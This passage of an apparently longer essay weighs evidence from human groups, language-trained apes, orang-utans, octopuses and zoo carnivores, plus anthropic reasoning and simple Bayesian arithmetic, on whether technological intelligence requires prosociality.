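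An experiment in Papua New Guinea found behaviour of this kind. People gave more to members of their own language group. When someone had been ungenerous to a member of their group, they punished that person more severely if he or she spoke another language. This is consistent with the simulation, though people could have learned such favouritism without any history of war.

### Cooperation that stops at a boundary

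A difference in scale may partly reconcile the warlike state with Migliano and Vinicius's networks. The two may seem at odds because people learn little from enemies, and Migliano and Vinicius consider the evidence for peaceful contact between bands overwhelming, although they mention some conflict. But each simulated group stands for about three bands, while real alliances could be much larger. Choi and Bowles mention a battle between two coalitions of Aboriginal Australians that involved about 700 fighters. The bands within each coalition may have peacefully exchanged goods, spouses and techniques while the coalitions fought each other.

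Cumulative culture gives people a reason to cooperate with those outside their group. If larger networks hold more knowledge, a group that drives its neighbours away loses teachers and exchange partners. But this reason applies only to neighbours who have something to offer, and it favours tolerance. In the simulation's peaceful state, most people get along with outsiders because they benefit from it, and do nothing for their own group.

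The cultural route therefore mostly favours cooperation with partners and fellow group members. Tomasello and colleagues illustrate interdependence with two thieves, one who can pick locks and one who can crack safes. Neither would betray the other to the police, because neither could make a living alone, but their cooperation doesn't benefit their victims. Tomasello and colleagues also think that competition with other groups helped make people identify with their own, and that a group's norms don't bind outsiders as they bind members.

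Expectations about groups appear early in life. *Better Together* (Vizmathy, Begus and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which 17-month-olds expected members of the same group to help each other but did not expect them to help members of another group. The children might have learned this from the people around them, but they had at most 17 months to do so.

Premise 3 still holds, but these accounts of how technological minds became prosocial give little reason to expect general benevolence. The same accumulated skills and organisation that let farmers cooperate in large numbers also let them take land from hunter-gatherers. However, Choi and Bowles note that deliberate teaching, or even accidental exposure to other groups, can redirect or override hostility to outsiders. If so, how far human cooperation extends depends partly on what people happen to learn.

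## Curiosity and asking questions

Children watch and copy the people around them, and they also ask them questions. Someone who asks a question treats another mind as a source of knowledge, usually a willing one. Asking matters to the argument in a way the other links don't, because a species that built rockets but never asked about minds would not wonder whether intelligence goes with kindness. If animals come to ask questions only among cooperative partners, then cooperation is necessary for taking part in this inquiry, in addition to whatever it did for technology.

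People often say that apes trained to use language answered questions but never asked one. If that is true, asking questions seems to be distinctively human, and human cooperation would be an obvious explanation.

### What the language-trained apes did

Holbo (2016), in *Distributed Disconfirmation*, looked into whether other primates ask questions, expecting to find that they do. The only book he found that addressed the matter directly was a 2006 work on the origins of choral singing, in which the ethnomusicologist Joseph Jordania argued that they don't. Jordania had gone through the published conversations between apes and their trainers. The chimpanzees Nim and Washoe had signs for words like "who" and "what" and answered sensibly when humans used them, but Jordania found that only the humans asked questions. When the apes started a conversation, they made statements ("Bird there") or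 demands ("Tickle me").

His best evidence comes from Ann and David Premack, who taught a chimpanzee called Sarah. In 1983 they wrote that Sarah understood questions but never asked any, not even where her trainer was going after a lesson. She sometimes took the trainers' words, repeated the questions they had asked her, and then repeated her own answers.

*Teaching Language to an Ape* (Premack and Premack, 1972), an earlier report, makes this less surprising. It describes how Sarah wrote with coloured plastic pieces on a magnetic board, using about 130 words with 75–80% reliability. The trainer put a piece that served as a question mark between two objects, such as two cups, and Sarah had to replace it with the word for "same" or "different". So the question mark marked a gap for her to fill. In these exercises the trainers supplied her with the possible answers, so she had little to write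 a question with.

The Premacks thought a chimpanzee might ask where its daily food was if the food failed to appear at the usual time and place. They never tried this with Sarah, because for their purposes "it was easier to teach Sarah to answer questions". She did learn that her requests had effects. She once asked the trainer to give an apple to Gussie, another chimpanzee. When the trainer obliged, Sarah lost the apple, and she didn't make that request again.

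*Representational Capacity and Accessibility of Knowledge* contrasts Premack's lessons with the more playful style of Allen and Beatrice Gardner, who taught Washoe to sign. Premack conceded that his chimpanzees were "the victims of a very scholastically inclined experimenter". Sarah's failure to ask questions is therefore weak evidence about what chimpanzees can do. Washoe's failure is better evidence because, according to Jordania, the Gardners wanted her to ask questions.

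Jordania's case about Kanzi and Panbanisha, two of the apes Sue Savage-Rumbaugh studied, relies on the fact that she and her colleagues never seem to have claimed that either ape asked anything. One reader of Holbo's post found this telling, since a question would have been much bigger news than another report about the size of an ape's vocabulary. That seems right for the grammar of questions, which the reader had in mind, but it is less convincing for a puzzled look or a gesture, which researchers might not have recorded as a question.

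Jordania knew of one reported exception. When a food dispenser broke down, a chimpanzee called Lana produced "?You move food into room". Jordania found it odd that an ape would question a machine, which couldn't answer, but never its trainers. But the sentence reads like a request for food, whoever Lana meant it for.

Researchers who work with signing chimpanzees reject the claim. People who use American Sign Language mark a question by holding a sign for longer while raising their eyebrows, tilting their head and keeping eye contact. *Sign modulation by chimpanzees to produce interrogatives* (Dombrausky, 2018) measured signs in archived videos of chimpanzees. When the chimpanzees had this questioning look, they held a sign an average of 0.6 seconds longer when they made a single sign and 0.4 seconds longer when they made several. *Chimpanzees coordinate interrogative markers to ask questions*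 (Dombrausky, Jensvold and colleagues, 2023) describes such questions in conversation. In *Interactive use of sign language by cross-fostered chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Jensvold and Gardner, 2000), a person responded to a chimpanzee's signs with an on-topic question, an off-topic question or a negative statement. The chimpanzees repeated, adjusted or changed their signs in ways that suited the reply.

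The timing is evidence that the chimpanzees had picked up the form of a question. It doesn't show whether they wanted information, because a chimpanzee that signs "apple" with raised eyebrows may just be requesting an apple. Warneken and Tomasello noted that most of what language-trained apes produce is requests. The claim that they never asked a question is therefore too strong, and depends partly on what counts as a question. It is much safer to say that they rarely, if ever, asked for information.

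### Asking to do and asking to tell

Holbo distinguishes "asking to do" from "asking to tell". A cat that cries at a closed door is asking someone to do something. It is much harder to find an animal that asks another for information. Bees dance to tell their companions where flowers are, but Holbo knows of no bee that dances to get another bee to dance. Animals also learn a lot by looking where others look, but he thinks this is only a marginal case of questioning, because informing others is a secondary function of looking.

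Even in people, it can be hard to tell a question from a request. One of Holbo's readers pointed out that when a small child asks where its mother is, sometimes only the mother will do, and a truthful answer satisfies the child only for a while. The Premacks' missing-food test would have the same problem, since a chimpanzee that wrote "My food is ?" might just want to be fed. In a better version, the experimenter would tell the chimpanzee where the food was and see whether it went there or kept asking.

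A question without language would need similar signs. The animal should turn to companions that know more than it does, and do so most when it has most to learn. It should use what it finds out and stop once it knows. It should also signal to its companion that it wants something from them, which most candidate behaviours don't do.

Jordania cites evidence that human babies produce a questioning intonation before their first birthday, and he puts children's understanding of other people's beliefs at about age four. If so, children can ask questions before they have a sophisticated theory of mind, and apes' limits in that area may not be what stopped them from asking. Holbo warns that we call a baby's rising tone a question because we know it will develop into one. Adults who respond to it as a question may help it become one, which Sarah's teachers were not trying to do with her.

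### Watching as a way of asking

The closest thing to a question among wild apes may be peering, in which one animal watches closely what another is doing. Orang-utans peer mostly at individuals that know more than they do, especially when there is a lot to learn, and then practise what they saw. Peering meets most of the conditions above, though the animal being watched doesn't answer and only has to tolerate the attention.

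Schuppli, Forss and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of sociability on exploratory tendency and innovation repertoires*, compared orang-utans at two similar peat swamp forests, Suaq in Sumatra and Tuanan in Borneo. Suaq has 7.4 orang-utans per square kilometre and Tuanan has 3.8. The researchers followed 21 young animals and 11 of their mothers. Infants at Suaq had about twice as many companions on average as those at Tuanan, and spent more of their time close to others.

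The young at Suaq had more of these opportunities and also made more use of them. Schuppli and colleagues' estimates imply that they peered about three and a half times as often as young of the same age at Tuanan. They even peered more often per hour at their own mothers, who are constantly available to infants in both places. They also explored objects nearly twice as often, by pulling them apart or trying to eat them. They played with objects only slightly more, so they weren't just livelier.

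The difference lasted into independence and adulthood, when orang-utans at Suaq explored about twice as often as those at Tuanan. Mothers at Suaq explored more even when they had no adult company. Company also had an immediate effect at both sites, adding about 0.08 explorations an hour (roughly one every 12 hours), almost as much as the gap between the two populations (0.09). The orang-utans at Suaq use 17 techniques to feed on insects. Those at Tuanan use eight of these, plus one that isn't possible at Suaq.

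We would expect this if sociable surroundings made animals more curious, but there are only two populations, of different species. Inheritance may explain part of the gap, as the zoo tests by Forss and colleagues suggest. Food may explain some of it too, since Sumatran forests are more productive.

Mörchen, Luhn and colleagues (2024), in *Orangutan males make increased use of social learning opportunities*, tested whether food availability affected peering at the same two sites. Over 18 years, observers recorded 1,384 associations between 71 migrant males and other orang-utans, and 360 instances of peering. The migrants peered more when food was plentiful, even after allowing for time spent within two metres of each other. Migrants at Suaq peered more than those at Tuanan, even after accounting for food. An earlier study by the same group found that males peered most when they had just arrived,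 and less as they got to know the area.

These males are looking for information from animals that have no family reason to help them. The residents don't teach them, but the males only need to be allowed to watch. Residents seem to tolerate this more when they have less to lose, which may be when there is enough food to go round.

### Teachers first, curiosity later

van Schaik, Pradhan and Tennie (2019), in *Teaching and curiosity*, propose that two changes sped up human cultural evolution before farming began. The first was teaching, some time after 500,000 years ago, and the second was curiosity, about 75,000 years ago.

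Van Schaik and colleagues note that early stone tools changed little over hundreds of thousands of years. If people had been copying and improving one another's techniques, the tools should have improved in some consistent direction. They suspect that each toolmaker largely reinvented the technique, with some prompting from others, as they think wild apes do. Later toolmakers prepared a stone core, struck points from it and fixed these to wooden handles with adhesive and bindings. Van Schaik and colleagues doubt that even a modern person could work out the whole sequence alone.

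Van Schaik and colleagues' explanation is verbal teaching. They don't think better imitation is enough, because apes that grow up with humans learn to imitate, and so probably had the potential all along. A teacher who can talk can explain steps whose purpose isn't obvious, and the pupil can skip the long series of inventions that led to the current technique. They attribute the willingness to teach to cooperative breeding, so the doubts about whether shared infant care makes a species generous also apply to this part of their proposal.

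It also conflicts with Caldwell and colleagues' view that simple cumulative culture came before teaching. Lucas, Kings and colleagues (2020), in *The value of teaching increases with tool complexity in cumulative cultural evolution*, add that a theory that starts with teaching can't explain why teaching evolved. Brandl, Mace and Heyes (2023), in *The cultural evolution of teaching*, develop Heyes's idea that people learn to teach from one another, and argue that children do this using general abilities and motives to help that they already have. Teaching may then have become important once tools were complicated enough to need it. This fits van Schaik and colleagues' dates quite well, but makes teaching less of a starting point.

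The second stage depends on a difference between captive apes, which are known for being inventive, and wild apes, which are wary of anything new. Young wild orang-utans explore unfamiliar items only after a trusted elder, at first always the mother, has handled them. In one experiment, wild chimpanzees failed to recognise another way of getting honey out of a hole, even with the solution in reach. Chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stones in fundamentally the same way for at least 4,300 years. This caution makes sense for a long-lived animal, since new things can be dangerous. But captive orang-utans with early and extensive human contact are far more curious, so van Schaik and colleagues think apes have a latent curiosity that appears only under the right conditions.

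Van Schaik and colleagues suggest that this happened to some of our ancestors when their usual ways of getting food suddenly failed, perhaps after the Toba volcano erupted. People had to try unfamiliar foods and places, and their descendants spread rapidly out of Africa with more varied technology. A dormant capacity could have become active in time to help, whereas a population that had to wait for new genes would probably have died out first. The researchers call the idea radical and say it needs testing.

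The crisis is the weakest part of this explanation. The captive orang-utans became curious through contact with people, not through hardship, and the migrant males at Suaq and Tuanan peered less when food was short. The evidence from living apes therefore better supports safety and company as the trigger. Hunger may make an animal try things it would otherwise avoid without making it more inquisitive.

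The date is also open to question. Boeckx (2023), in *What made us "hunter-gatherers of words"*, argues that the traits of modern humans appeared piecemeal over a long period, not in a "great leap forward". He mainly disputes the idea that a few mutations suddenly transformed the mind. Van Schaik and colleagues' account doesn't require such mutations, but it does require a fairly abrupt change in behaviour. Boeckx favours the self-domestication hypothesis and notes that less aggressive animals often have less fear of novelty. Curiosity might then have grown gradually with tolerance, without any crisis.

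Van Schaik and colleagues use "curiosity" to mean an interest in new things and places, which is different from asking people questions. Even so, their order of events counts against the view that cooperation is enough to make a species inquisitive. By their dates, people could have had willing, talking teachers for more than 400,000 years before curiosity took off.

### Whether the partner has to be cooperative

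Someone who asks a question needs an answer that is true often enough to be worth having. Suppose that a true answer is worth V, a false one does harm L, asking costs c, and the other person tells the truth with probability p. Asking pays when

pV − (1 − p)L > c

Suppose a true answer about where to find food is worth 10, a false one wastes 4, and asking uses up 1. Asking is then worthwhile if the probability p of a true answer is above 5/14, or about 36%. So it can make sense to question somebody who lies more often than not, especially if the asker can easily check the answer.

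People may tell the truth out of goodwill, but also for payment, out of fear or to protect their reputation. Police officers get useful answers from reluctant suspects. Rivals can also be informative by accident. Holbo imagines a chimpanzee that follows a rival's gaze to find hidden food, and a rival that looks the wrong way on purpose. Asking is of little use when partners deceive like that most of the time. So question-asking depends on informative partners, and cooperation matters because it is a common reason for partners to be informative.

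Learning to ask questions probably depends more on other people's kindness than asking them later does. A one-year-old can't offer anything in return for answers or punish a lie, so someone has to be willing to answer anyway. But that person can be a parent or grandparent who has no interest in helping other people's children.

The habit of asking about minds, the kind of question that matters for this argument, might have come partly from rivalry, as the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis would suggest. But an animal that wonders what its rivals are planning can't expect them to answer honestly.

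## Intelligent animals with little social learning

Most of the animals discussed so far live in groups, but several animals that live and learn mostly alone are also intelligent, at least if intelligence means flexible problem-solving. Such animals would be hard to find if intelligence itself led to cooperation or depended on it.

### What octopuses can do

Octopuses and humans last shared an ancestor more than 500 million years ago, so octopuses evolved their large nervous systems independently of ours. An octopus can have 500 million nerve cells, and up to 60% of them lie outside the central brain and help control the arms.

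*Grow Smart and Die Young* (Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) reports that octopuses eat clams and similar animals in several ways, depending on the prey's size and species. They may pull the shell open, or drill a hole in it and inject a toxin. In laboratories they take the lids off jars. Veined octopuses carry pairs of coconut shells across the seabed and assemble them into a shelter when they need one. This might involve planning, but Amodio and colleagues note that the animals may only have learned to associate the shells with an earlier escape.

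In *Pull or Push?* (2016), Richter, Hochner and Kuba trained seven octopuses to open an L-shaped container of food, then put it behind a clear partition with a tight hole. The octopuses had to push and pull the container through the hole. The researchers later changed the container's starting position, replaced the clear partition with an opaque one, and finally varied the position at random. The octopuses slowed down at the start of each new stage but adapted quickly, and all seven succeeded at every stage.

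Octopuses get almost no help from one another. Cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) typically live for less than two years, and many die after breeding once. Parents don't look after their young once they hatch. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* reports cannibalism in 21 of the 79 species it covers, with hardly any data on the rest. When cephalopods show social skill, they often use it against rivals. A small male cuttlefish can court a female with one side of his body while the other side imitates a female's colours to fool a larger male.

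Some of the evidence for octopus learning is less secure than people tend to assume. Boal (1996), in *A Review of Simultaneous Visual Discrimination as a Method of Training Octopuses*, reviewed experiments in which octopuses learned to choose between two objects. The trainers usually held the objects by hand, so they could have influenced the animals unintentionally. When Boal stood behind barriers to prevent this, four octopuses failed to learn the task. In a later experiment with eight octopuses, only one clearly improved in 80 trials.

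*Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus* (Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues, 2017) raises similar doubts about experiments in which the rewarded and unrewarded objects swap roles. Richter's puzzle is less open to this objection, because a trainer's hint would not help an octopus much to get an awkwardly shaped box through a hole.

### Whether octopuses learn by watching

In *Observational Learning in Octopus vulgaris*, Fiorito and Scotto (1992) claimed that octopuses can learn from each other. They trained some octopuses to attack a red ball and others to attack a white one, rewarding the correct choice with fish and punishing the wrong one with an electric shock. Untrained octopuses that watched the trained ones tended to choose the ball they had seen attacked, whichever colour it was. They also learned faster than the trained octopuses had, and kept making the right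 choice for five days without further training.

Critics objected that octopuses like red anyway. The National Wildlife Federation's *Armed But Not Dangerous* reports that untrained octopuses preferred the red ball by more than three to one. But in Boal's figures they chose it only 53% of the time on the first day of testing, and 78% by the fifth. A liking for red also can't explain why octopuses that had watched attacks on the white ball chose white.

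The psychologist Gerald Biederman offered an explanation that covers both colours. Octopuses hesitate to attack unfamiliar objects, so the watchers may simply have got used to the ball they repeatedly saw attacked. Other critics thought the demonstration had only drawn the watchers' attention to one of the balls. That would still be social learning in the broad sense, although the watchers would not have learned a technique. Another team reported consistent results but published only an abstract.

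An octopus that learns from everything it sees could learn from another octopus in the same way as it learns from a crab. It may therefore not have needed to evolve a separate ability to learn by watching others, which had also seemed an odd thing for a solitary animal to evolve. Octopuses may also be less solitary than their reputation. Amodio and colleagues mention populations that live in clusters of dens and interact often, and one species in which mates share dens and food.

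Even if Fiorito and Scotto were right, their experiment would not show that octopuses are cooperative. The trained octopuses were only trying to get fish and gained nothing by informing the watchers.

### Why octopuses became clever

Amodio and colleagues think cephalopods evolved intelligence because they lost their external shells. Their ancestors were like snails, and around 530 million years ago their shells became buoyancy devices. Their central brains seem to have developed at about the same time, perhaps to coordinate their arms. Around 275 million years ago, the shell moved inside the body in the ancestors of cuttlefish and squid, and disappeared in the ancestors of octopuses.

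Cephalopods that lost their outer shells could live in many more places, where they needed new ways to find food. South African common octopuses eat more than 35 species, many of which they have to find in crevices or extract from shells. Soft bodies also attracted predators, which favoured quick decisions and good disguises. An animal that will probably be eaten soon does best to breed early, so predators may also explain why octopuses have such short lives. Nautiluses, which kept their outer shells, live up to 20 years and breed several times.

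Like cephalopods, several groups of sea slugs and their relatives lost their shells and evolved fast life histories, but they developed defences such as poisons rather than large brains. Amodio and colleagues suggest that cephalopods already had fairly complex brains when they lost their shells, so further brain growth was an easier solution for them. This is plausible, but it means that predators and difficult food aren't enough by themselves to make an animal clever.

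The 2026 comparison of 79 cephalopod species supports the emphasis on surroundings. Species that live on or near the seafloor, where there is more food and variety than in open water, tend to have larger brains. This association was about two-thirds as strong as the one between brain size and body size. Sociable species tended to have slightly smaller brains than solitary ones, but the difference could easily be zero. The data can't show whether the seafloor favoured larger brains or larger brains let animals live there.

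Neither account requires cooperation. Amodio and colleagues allow that social challenges may have played a part, mainly because a cephalopod looking for a mate risks being eaten. That pressure is closer to the rivalry in the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis than to a prosocial one.

### A bolted box for zoo carnivores

Scientific American's *Animals with Big Brains Are Better at Problem Solving* describes an experiment led by the zoologist Sarah Benson-Amram. Between 2007 and 2009, she and her colleagues tested 140 animals from 39 species of carnivores (the order of mammals that includes cats, dogs and bears) at nine North American zoos. Each animal had 30 minutes to get its favourite food out of a steel mesh box by sliding a bolt sideways or tipping the box until the bolt fell open. Smaller species got a smaller box.

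Forty-nine of the animals (35%) opened it. In the table, relative brain size is above zero if a family's brains are larger than expected for its body weight:

| Family | Animals tested | Opened the box | Relative brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears | 13 | 9 (69%) | 0.20 |
| Raccoon family | 13 | 7 (54%) | 0.08 |
| Weasel family | 17 | 8 (47%) | −0.01 |
| Cats | 52 | 15 (29%) | −0.09 |
| Hyenas | 7 | 2 (29%) | −0.19 |
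| Red pandas | 4 | 1 (25%) | 0.19 |
| Civet family | 4 | 1 (25%) | −0.15 |
| Dog family | 25 | 6 (24%) | 0.19 |
| Mongooses | 5 | 0 | −0.42 |

Species with larger brains for their body weight did better, after the researchers allowed for shared ancestry. Group size made no detectable difference. Banded mongooses, which live in groups of about 24, did no better than black bears and wolverines, which live alone. A model with group size as its only predictor fitted the results hardly better than a model with no predictors. The researchers also compared solitary species directly with social ones, but the range of plausible values was too wide for the comparison to be informative.

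An earlier analysis of 153 carnivore species found no difference in relative brain size between social and solitary ones, which is evidence against the idea that social life helped indirectly by producing larger brains.

The bears are the clearest evidence against a link between intelligence and social life. They mostly live alone, yet they were the most successful family. The dog family, which includes pack hunters such as wolves, has brains about as large for its body weight but did much worse, so something other than brain size must have helped the bears. It may have been strength, since a bear can easily turn a box over, although heavier species did worse overall once the researchers allowed for brain size. It may also have been persistence. Among species with at least three animals tested, those that worked at the box for longer were significantly more likely to open it. *In what sense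 are dogs special?* describes a similar doubt about meerkats, whose success at physical problems may come from persistence more than from understanding.

One box is a narrow test of intelligence, and the researchers tested at most nine animals of any species. Still, the animals that opened it got faster with practice, which suggests they had learned how it worked and weren't just lucky.

Other research complicates the finding about group size. *Big Cat Coalitions* reports that lions did better than leopards and tigers on a similar box, and notes that comparisons across a whole order can hide differences within families. According to the 2026 cephalopod paper, a recent meta-analysis found that sociality and cognitive ability go together, both across and within species. Most of that evidence comes from mammals and birds, and none from cephalopods. Social life may often favour intelligence,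 but the bears and octopuses are good evidence that an animal can solve problems well without it.

Raccoons are another example, since they are less social than their relatives the coatis. In *Wild raccoons demonstrate flexibility and individuality in innovative problem-solving* (2024), 8 of 35 wild raccoons learned to open a puzzle box that had only one solution. Raccoons that tried more kinds of actions on their first visit were more likely to succeed. One female, Willowherb, took more than 31 seconds to open her first door in 2016 and less than 5 seconds a year later.

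### Skills that evolve separately

Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, argue that animals evolve particular skills in response to particular needs, and don't have one general intelligence that social life could raise or lower. Dogs, for example, communicate unusually well with humans, but wolves are better at using physical clues to find hidden food and cooperate better with their own kind.

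New Caledonian crows cut tools from pandanus leaves, in shapes that differ between populations. They usually live in extended families, but the young seem to learn mostly by practising alone, with their parents' tools as a guide. The young end up making the same types of tool as their parents, though not always the same versions. The crows don't do especially well on tests of social learning compared with other birds. They can learn to work with a partner for food but don't seem to understand what the partner contributes.

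The crows therefore show that toolmaking doesn't require much skill at cooperating. They still learn partly from others, though, because a young crow without its parents' tools to copy might make worse ones. This fits the earlier experiments in which people improved baskets by examining finished ones.

### Short lives, awkward bodies or missing culture

No octopus, bear or raccoon has built technology that improves from one generation to the next. We would expect this if open-ended technology required cumulative culture but flexible problem-solving didn't. Cooperation could then be necessary for such technology but not for problem-solving.

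But these animals also have other disadvantages. An octopus has less than two years to learn, and it lives under water, where it can't light a fire. A bear has paws instead of hands. Perhaps a solitary animal with a longer life and a body better suited to making things would have invented a great deal on its own.

The point about bodies is reasonable, and it applies to octopuses even though Amodio and colleagues rate their dexterity as high as that of apes. Pottery and metalworking need heat, and culture wouldn't let octopuses build a furnace underwater. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* goes further and argues that an animal's body and surroundings determine how it explores and therefore what it can know. If so, we can't treat an octopus as a human mind that lacks a few advantages. However, chimpanzees and orang-utans have hands, live on land and live for decades,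 and they haven't developed open-ended technology either. They learn from one another, so the missing factor may be accurate transmission, larger brains or something else.

Short lives could be partly a result of learning without others. An animal that learns by trial and error gains less from a long youth than one that can absorb other animals' discoveries. In the model behind the cephalopod study, animals that learn alone do better to start using what they know early in life. For octopuses, though, predators may matter more, and these are the explanation Amodio and colleagues give.

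People also live too briefly to each invent all their technology alone. The Polar Inuit, for example, lost the kayak and did not reinvent it. A solitary octopus would learn more if it lived longer, but it would have to live enormously longer to match what people have learned from each other over many generations.

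## What observed minds can and cannot tell us about possible minds

Only one lineage on Earth has built open-ended technology, and its members cooperate. According to premise 4, this is a fact about the route our ancestors took, not about intelligence. More experiments on chimpanzees can't settle whether premise 4 is right, because the question is how much anyone can infer from a single success. Physicists and philosophers have studied the same problem when asking how common intelligent life is in the universe.

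### Mousetraps and planets

In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), the physicist Brandon Carter gives the example of a barn that is losing wheat. Suppose we think mice and rats are equally likely to be the main thieves, and we catch a mouse in a trap. If the trap could have caught either animal, the mouse is evidence that mice are to blame, since we would probably have caught a rat first if nearly all the thieves were rats. But if the trap was too small to catch a rat, we would have caught a mouse in either case, unless mice were very rare, so we should still think the two theories equally likely.

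Our own existence can bias what we observe. Carter coined the term "anthropic principle" in 1974 for the warning that we can only observe places and times that allow observers to exist. He later regretted the name, because the warning applies to any observer, not just humans. Bostrom calls the resulting biases observation selection effects. His chapter *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* applies the idea to the evolution of intelligent life on Earth. However rare intelligent life is, anyone who asks how common it is will find that it evolved on their own planet. Its evolution on Earth is therefore not evidence that planets like ours usually produce it. That fact counts only against the hypothesis that intelligent life is so improbable that we should expect none anywhere.

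Observing more intelligent beings would not be enough to show how often intelligence evolves. Bostrom imagines asking every intelligent being in the universe, by telepathy, whether intelligent life evolved on its planet. They would all say yes. We would also need to know how many had answered and how many planets there were.

### From evolution to artificial intelligence

Some writers have used human evolution to argue that engineers will soon build human-level AI. Hans Moravec, for example, compared the problem to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. If blind evolution could produce intelligence, the argument goes, engineers should be able to as well.

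Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, reply that this assumes intelligence wasn't extraordinarily hard to evolve. They compare two universes. In one, most planets with life develop human-level intelligence, and in the other only 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup> does. Every evolved civilisation in either universe would find that evolution had produced its ancestors, so we can't tell which universe we live in just from the fact that we evolved.

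The right conclusion depends on an unresolved dispute between two rules of reasoning, which Shulman and Bostrom explain with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails he creates a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers. If the group is everyone in the rooms, your chance of being in the first ten was 100% if the coin landed heads and 1% if it landed tails, so you should be about 99% sure of heads. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that there are many observers. This makes tails a hundred times more likely than heads before you see your room number, and seeing the number brings the odds back to even.

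If we accept the self-indication assumption, intelligence is almost certainly not very hard to evolve, because there would be vastly more observers like us if it were easy. Shulman and Bostrom concede that some people will object to reaching such a strong conclusion with hardly any evidence. Without this assumption, we have to look for facts that our existence didn't guarantee. Echolocation is one, because observers don't need it. If we thought it equally likely that 1% or 100% of planets like ours have animals that echolocate, finding bats here would make the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one. By contrast, we learn little about how easily nervous systems evolve from finding them on Earth, if observers need them.

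Octopuses, crows and elephants became good at solving problems independently of us, so evolution can probably get from a simple nervous system to a clever animal without extraordinary luck. In slides on the same subject, Shulman still leaves three possibilities open. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, the step from clever animal to human may be very hard, or the worm-like common ancestor of all these animals may have had an unusually good brain design by luck.

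The timing of evolution narrows this down a little. Suppose a burglar has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the burglars who succeed. Their hard locks will all seem to have taken about as long as each other, and about as long as the time left over, even if some locks were much harder than others. The hard locks correspond to improbable steps in evolution, and the time left over to the roughly one billion years that Earth may remain habitable. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that human evolution probably included fewer than eight such steps, and at most one in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. The take-off of cumulative culture might have been that step, but the model also allows that there were none in that period.

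Our own prosociality is some evidence that the trait is widespread, but only if technological observers can arise without it. If they need it, as they need a nervous system, we would find it in ourselves however rare it was.

### Two biases that are easy to confuse

Two biases could explain why the only technological minds we know are cooperative. The first, which we can call the route bias, applies if evolution can reach technology only through culture, and culture requires cooperation. Every evolved technological species will then cooperate. The second, the observer bias, arises because humans are products of one route, so the first example we find will have come by that route, however many others there are.

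A surveyor that owed its existence to none of the species it studied could catalogue every technological species in the galaxy without observer bias. Its catalogue would still have the route bias, because it would contain only minds that evolution can make. Meeting many alien civilisations could therefore correct the observer bias, but correcting the route bias would require a mind that didn't evolve.

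The observer bias may also influence which minds we consider worth studying. Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that humans judge species by things humans are good at, such as technology and control of the environment. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years and *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000, so a ranking by survival would put the crabs ahead of us. A cooperative species may similarly treat the achievements of large groups as the mark of real intelligence, and so exclude solitary minds.

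Slijepcevic (2020), in *Natural intelligence and anthropic reasoning*, objects that people who reason about observers usually count only creatures with science and technology. He thinks even bacteria observe in the relevant sense. The definition matters even if bacteria don't count. If flexible problem-solving were enough, octopuses and bears would show that an intelligent mind needn't be very cooperative. Premises 1 to 5 concern open-ended technology, so the sample includes only one lineage.

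### Three hypotheses and some numbers

There are at least three explanations for why technological minds on Earth are prosocial:

- **H1:** Technological intelligence requires prosociality, however a mind comes to have it.
- **H2:** Only the cultural route requires prosociality. Minds that reach technology in some other way might have it or lack it.
- **H3:** Not even the cultural route requires it. Our ancestors were prosocial by accident.

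Suppose we begin by thinking H1 and H2 equally likely, and all the technological minds we have observed came by the cultural route. Both hypotheses then predict with certainty that those minds will be prosocial. To update, we multiply the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gives to what we observed, then rescale so that the results add up to one. The probability of H1 becomes

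(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

So even odds stay even. The evidence discriminates only if H2 makes prosocial humans less than certain. If it makes them 80% likely, the probability of H1 becomes

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56

An 80% figure could arise from doubts about premise 1. Suppose there is a one in four chance that human intelligence came mainly from individual reasoning, as some evolutionary psychologists think. Suppose also that H2 gives prosocial humans a one in five chance if so, and makes them certain otherwise. Their overall probability under H2 is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8. Even quite serious doubts about the cultural route therefore give H1 only a small boost.

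Other observations would be more informative. The table starts from even odds between H1 and H2 and the assumption that, if H2 is true, half of the technological minds from other routes would be prosocial.

| Observation | Chance on H1 | Chance on H2 | H1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial humans, certain on H2 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Prosocial humans, 80% likely on H2 | 100% | 80% | 0.56 |
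| One prosocial mind from another route | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Three such minds, with independent origins | 100% | 12.5% | 0.89 |
| One mind from another route that is not prosocial | 0% | 50% | 0 |

The three minds would need independent origins, because related minds provide mostly the same evidence. Eight billion humans therefore count as one case. A single technological mind without any prosociality would be enough to refute H1, and an AI system might turn out to be such a mind.

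H1 is fragile because it is a claim about every possible case, but a more cautious version would be nearly as fragile. If it allowed 1% of technological minds to lack prosociality, a single counterexample would still reduce its probability from 0.5 to about 0.02.

H1 and H2 make prosocial humans certain, but H3 doesn't. If the three hypotheses start out equally likely and H3 gives prosocial humans a 50% chance, then observing that humans are prosocial raises H1 and H2 to 40% each and lowers H3 to 20%. The 50% depends on what we mean by prosociality. Tolerance of companions is common among animals, so finding it in humans barely counts against H3. For cooperative breeding, we could use the share of mammal species that have it, perhaps 3%, as the chance that humans have it by accident. H3 then falls to about 1.5%.

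We are considering prosociality because humans have it, so its rarity in this last result is weak evidence unless there is an independent reason to connect it with technology. Humans are also nearly hairless, which is rare among mammals, and the same arithmetic would support the theory that technology requires bare skin. Nobody takes that theory seriously, because nobody has suggested a plausible way in which bare skin would help. The evidence on teaching and tolerance provides such a reason for prosociality, but it provides hardly any for concern about others' welfare, so H3 remains a serious possibility for that kind of prosociality.

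### Testing the argument

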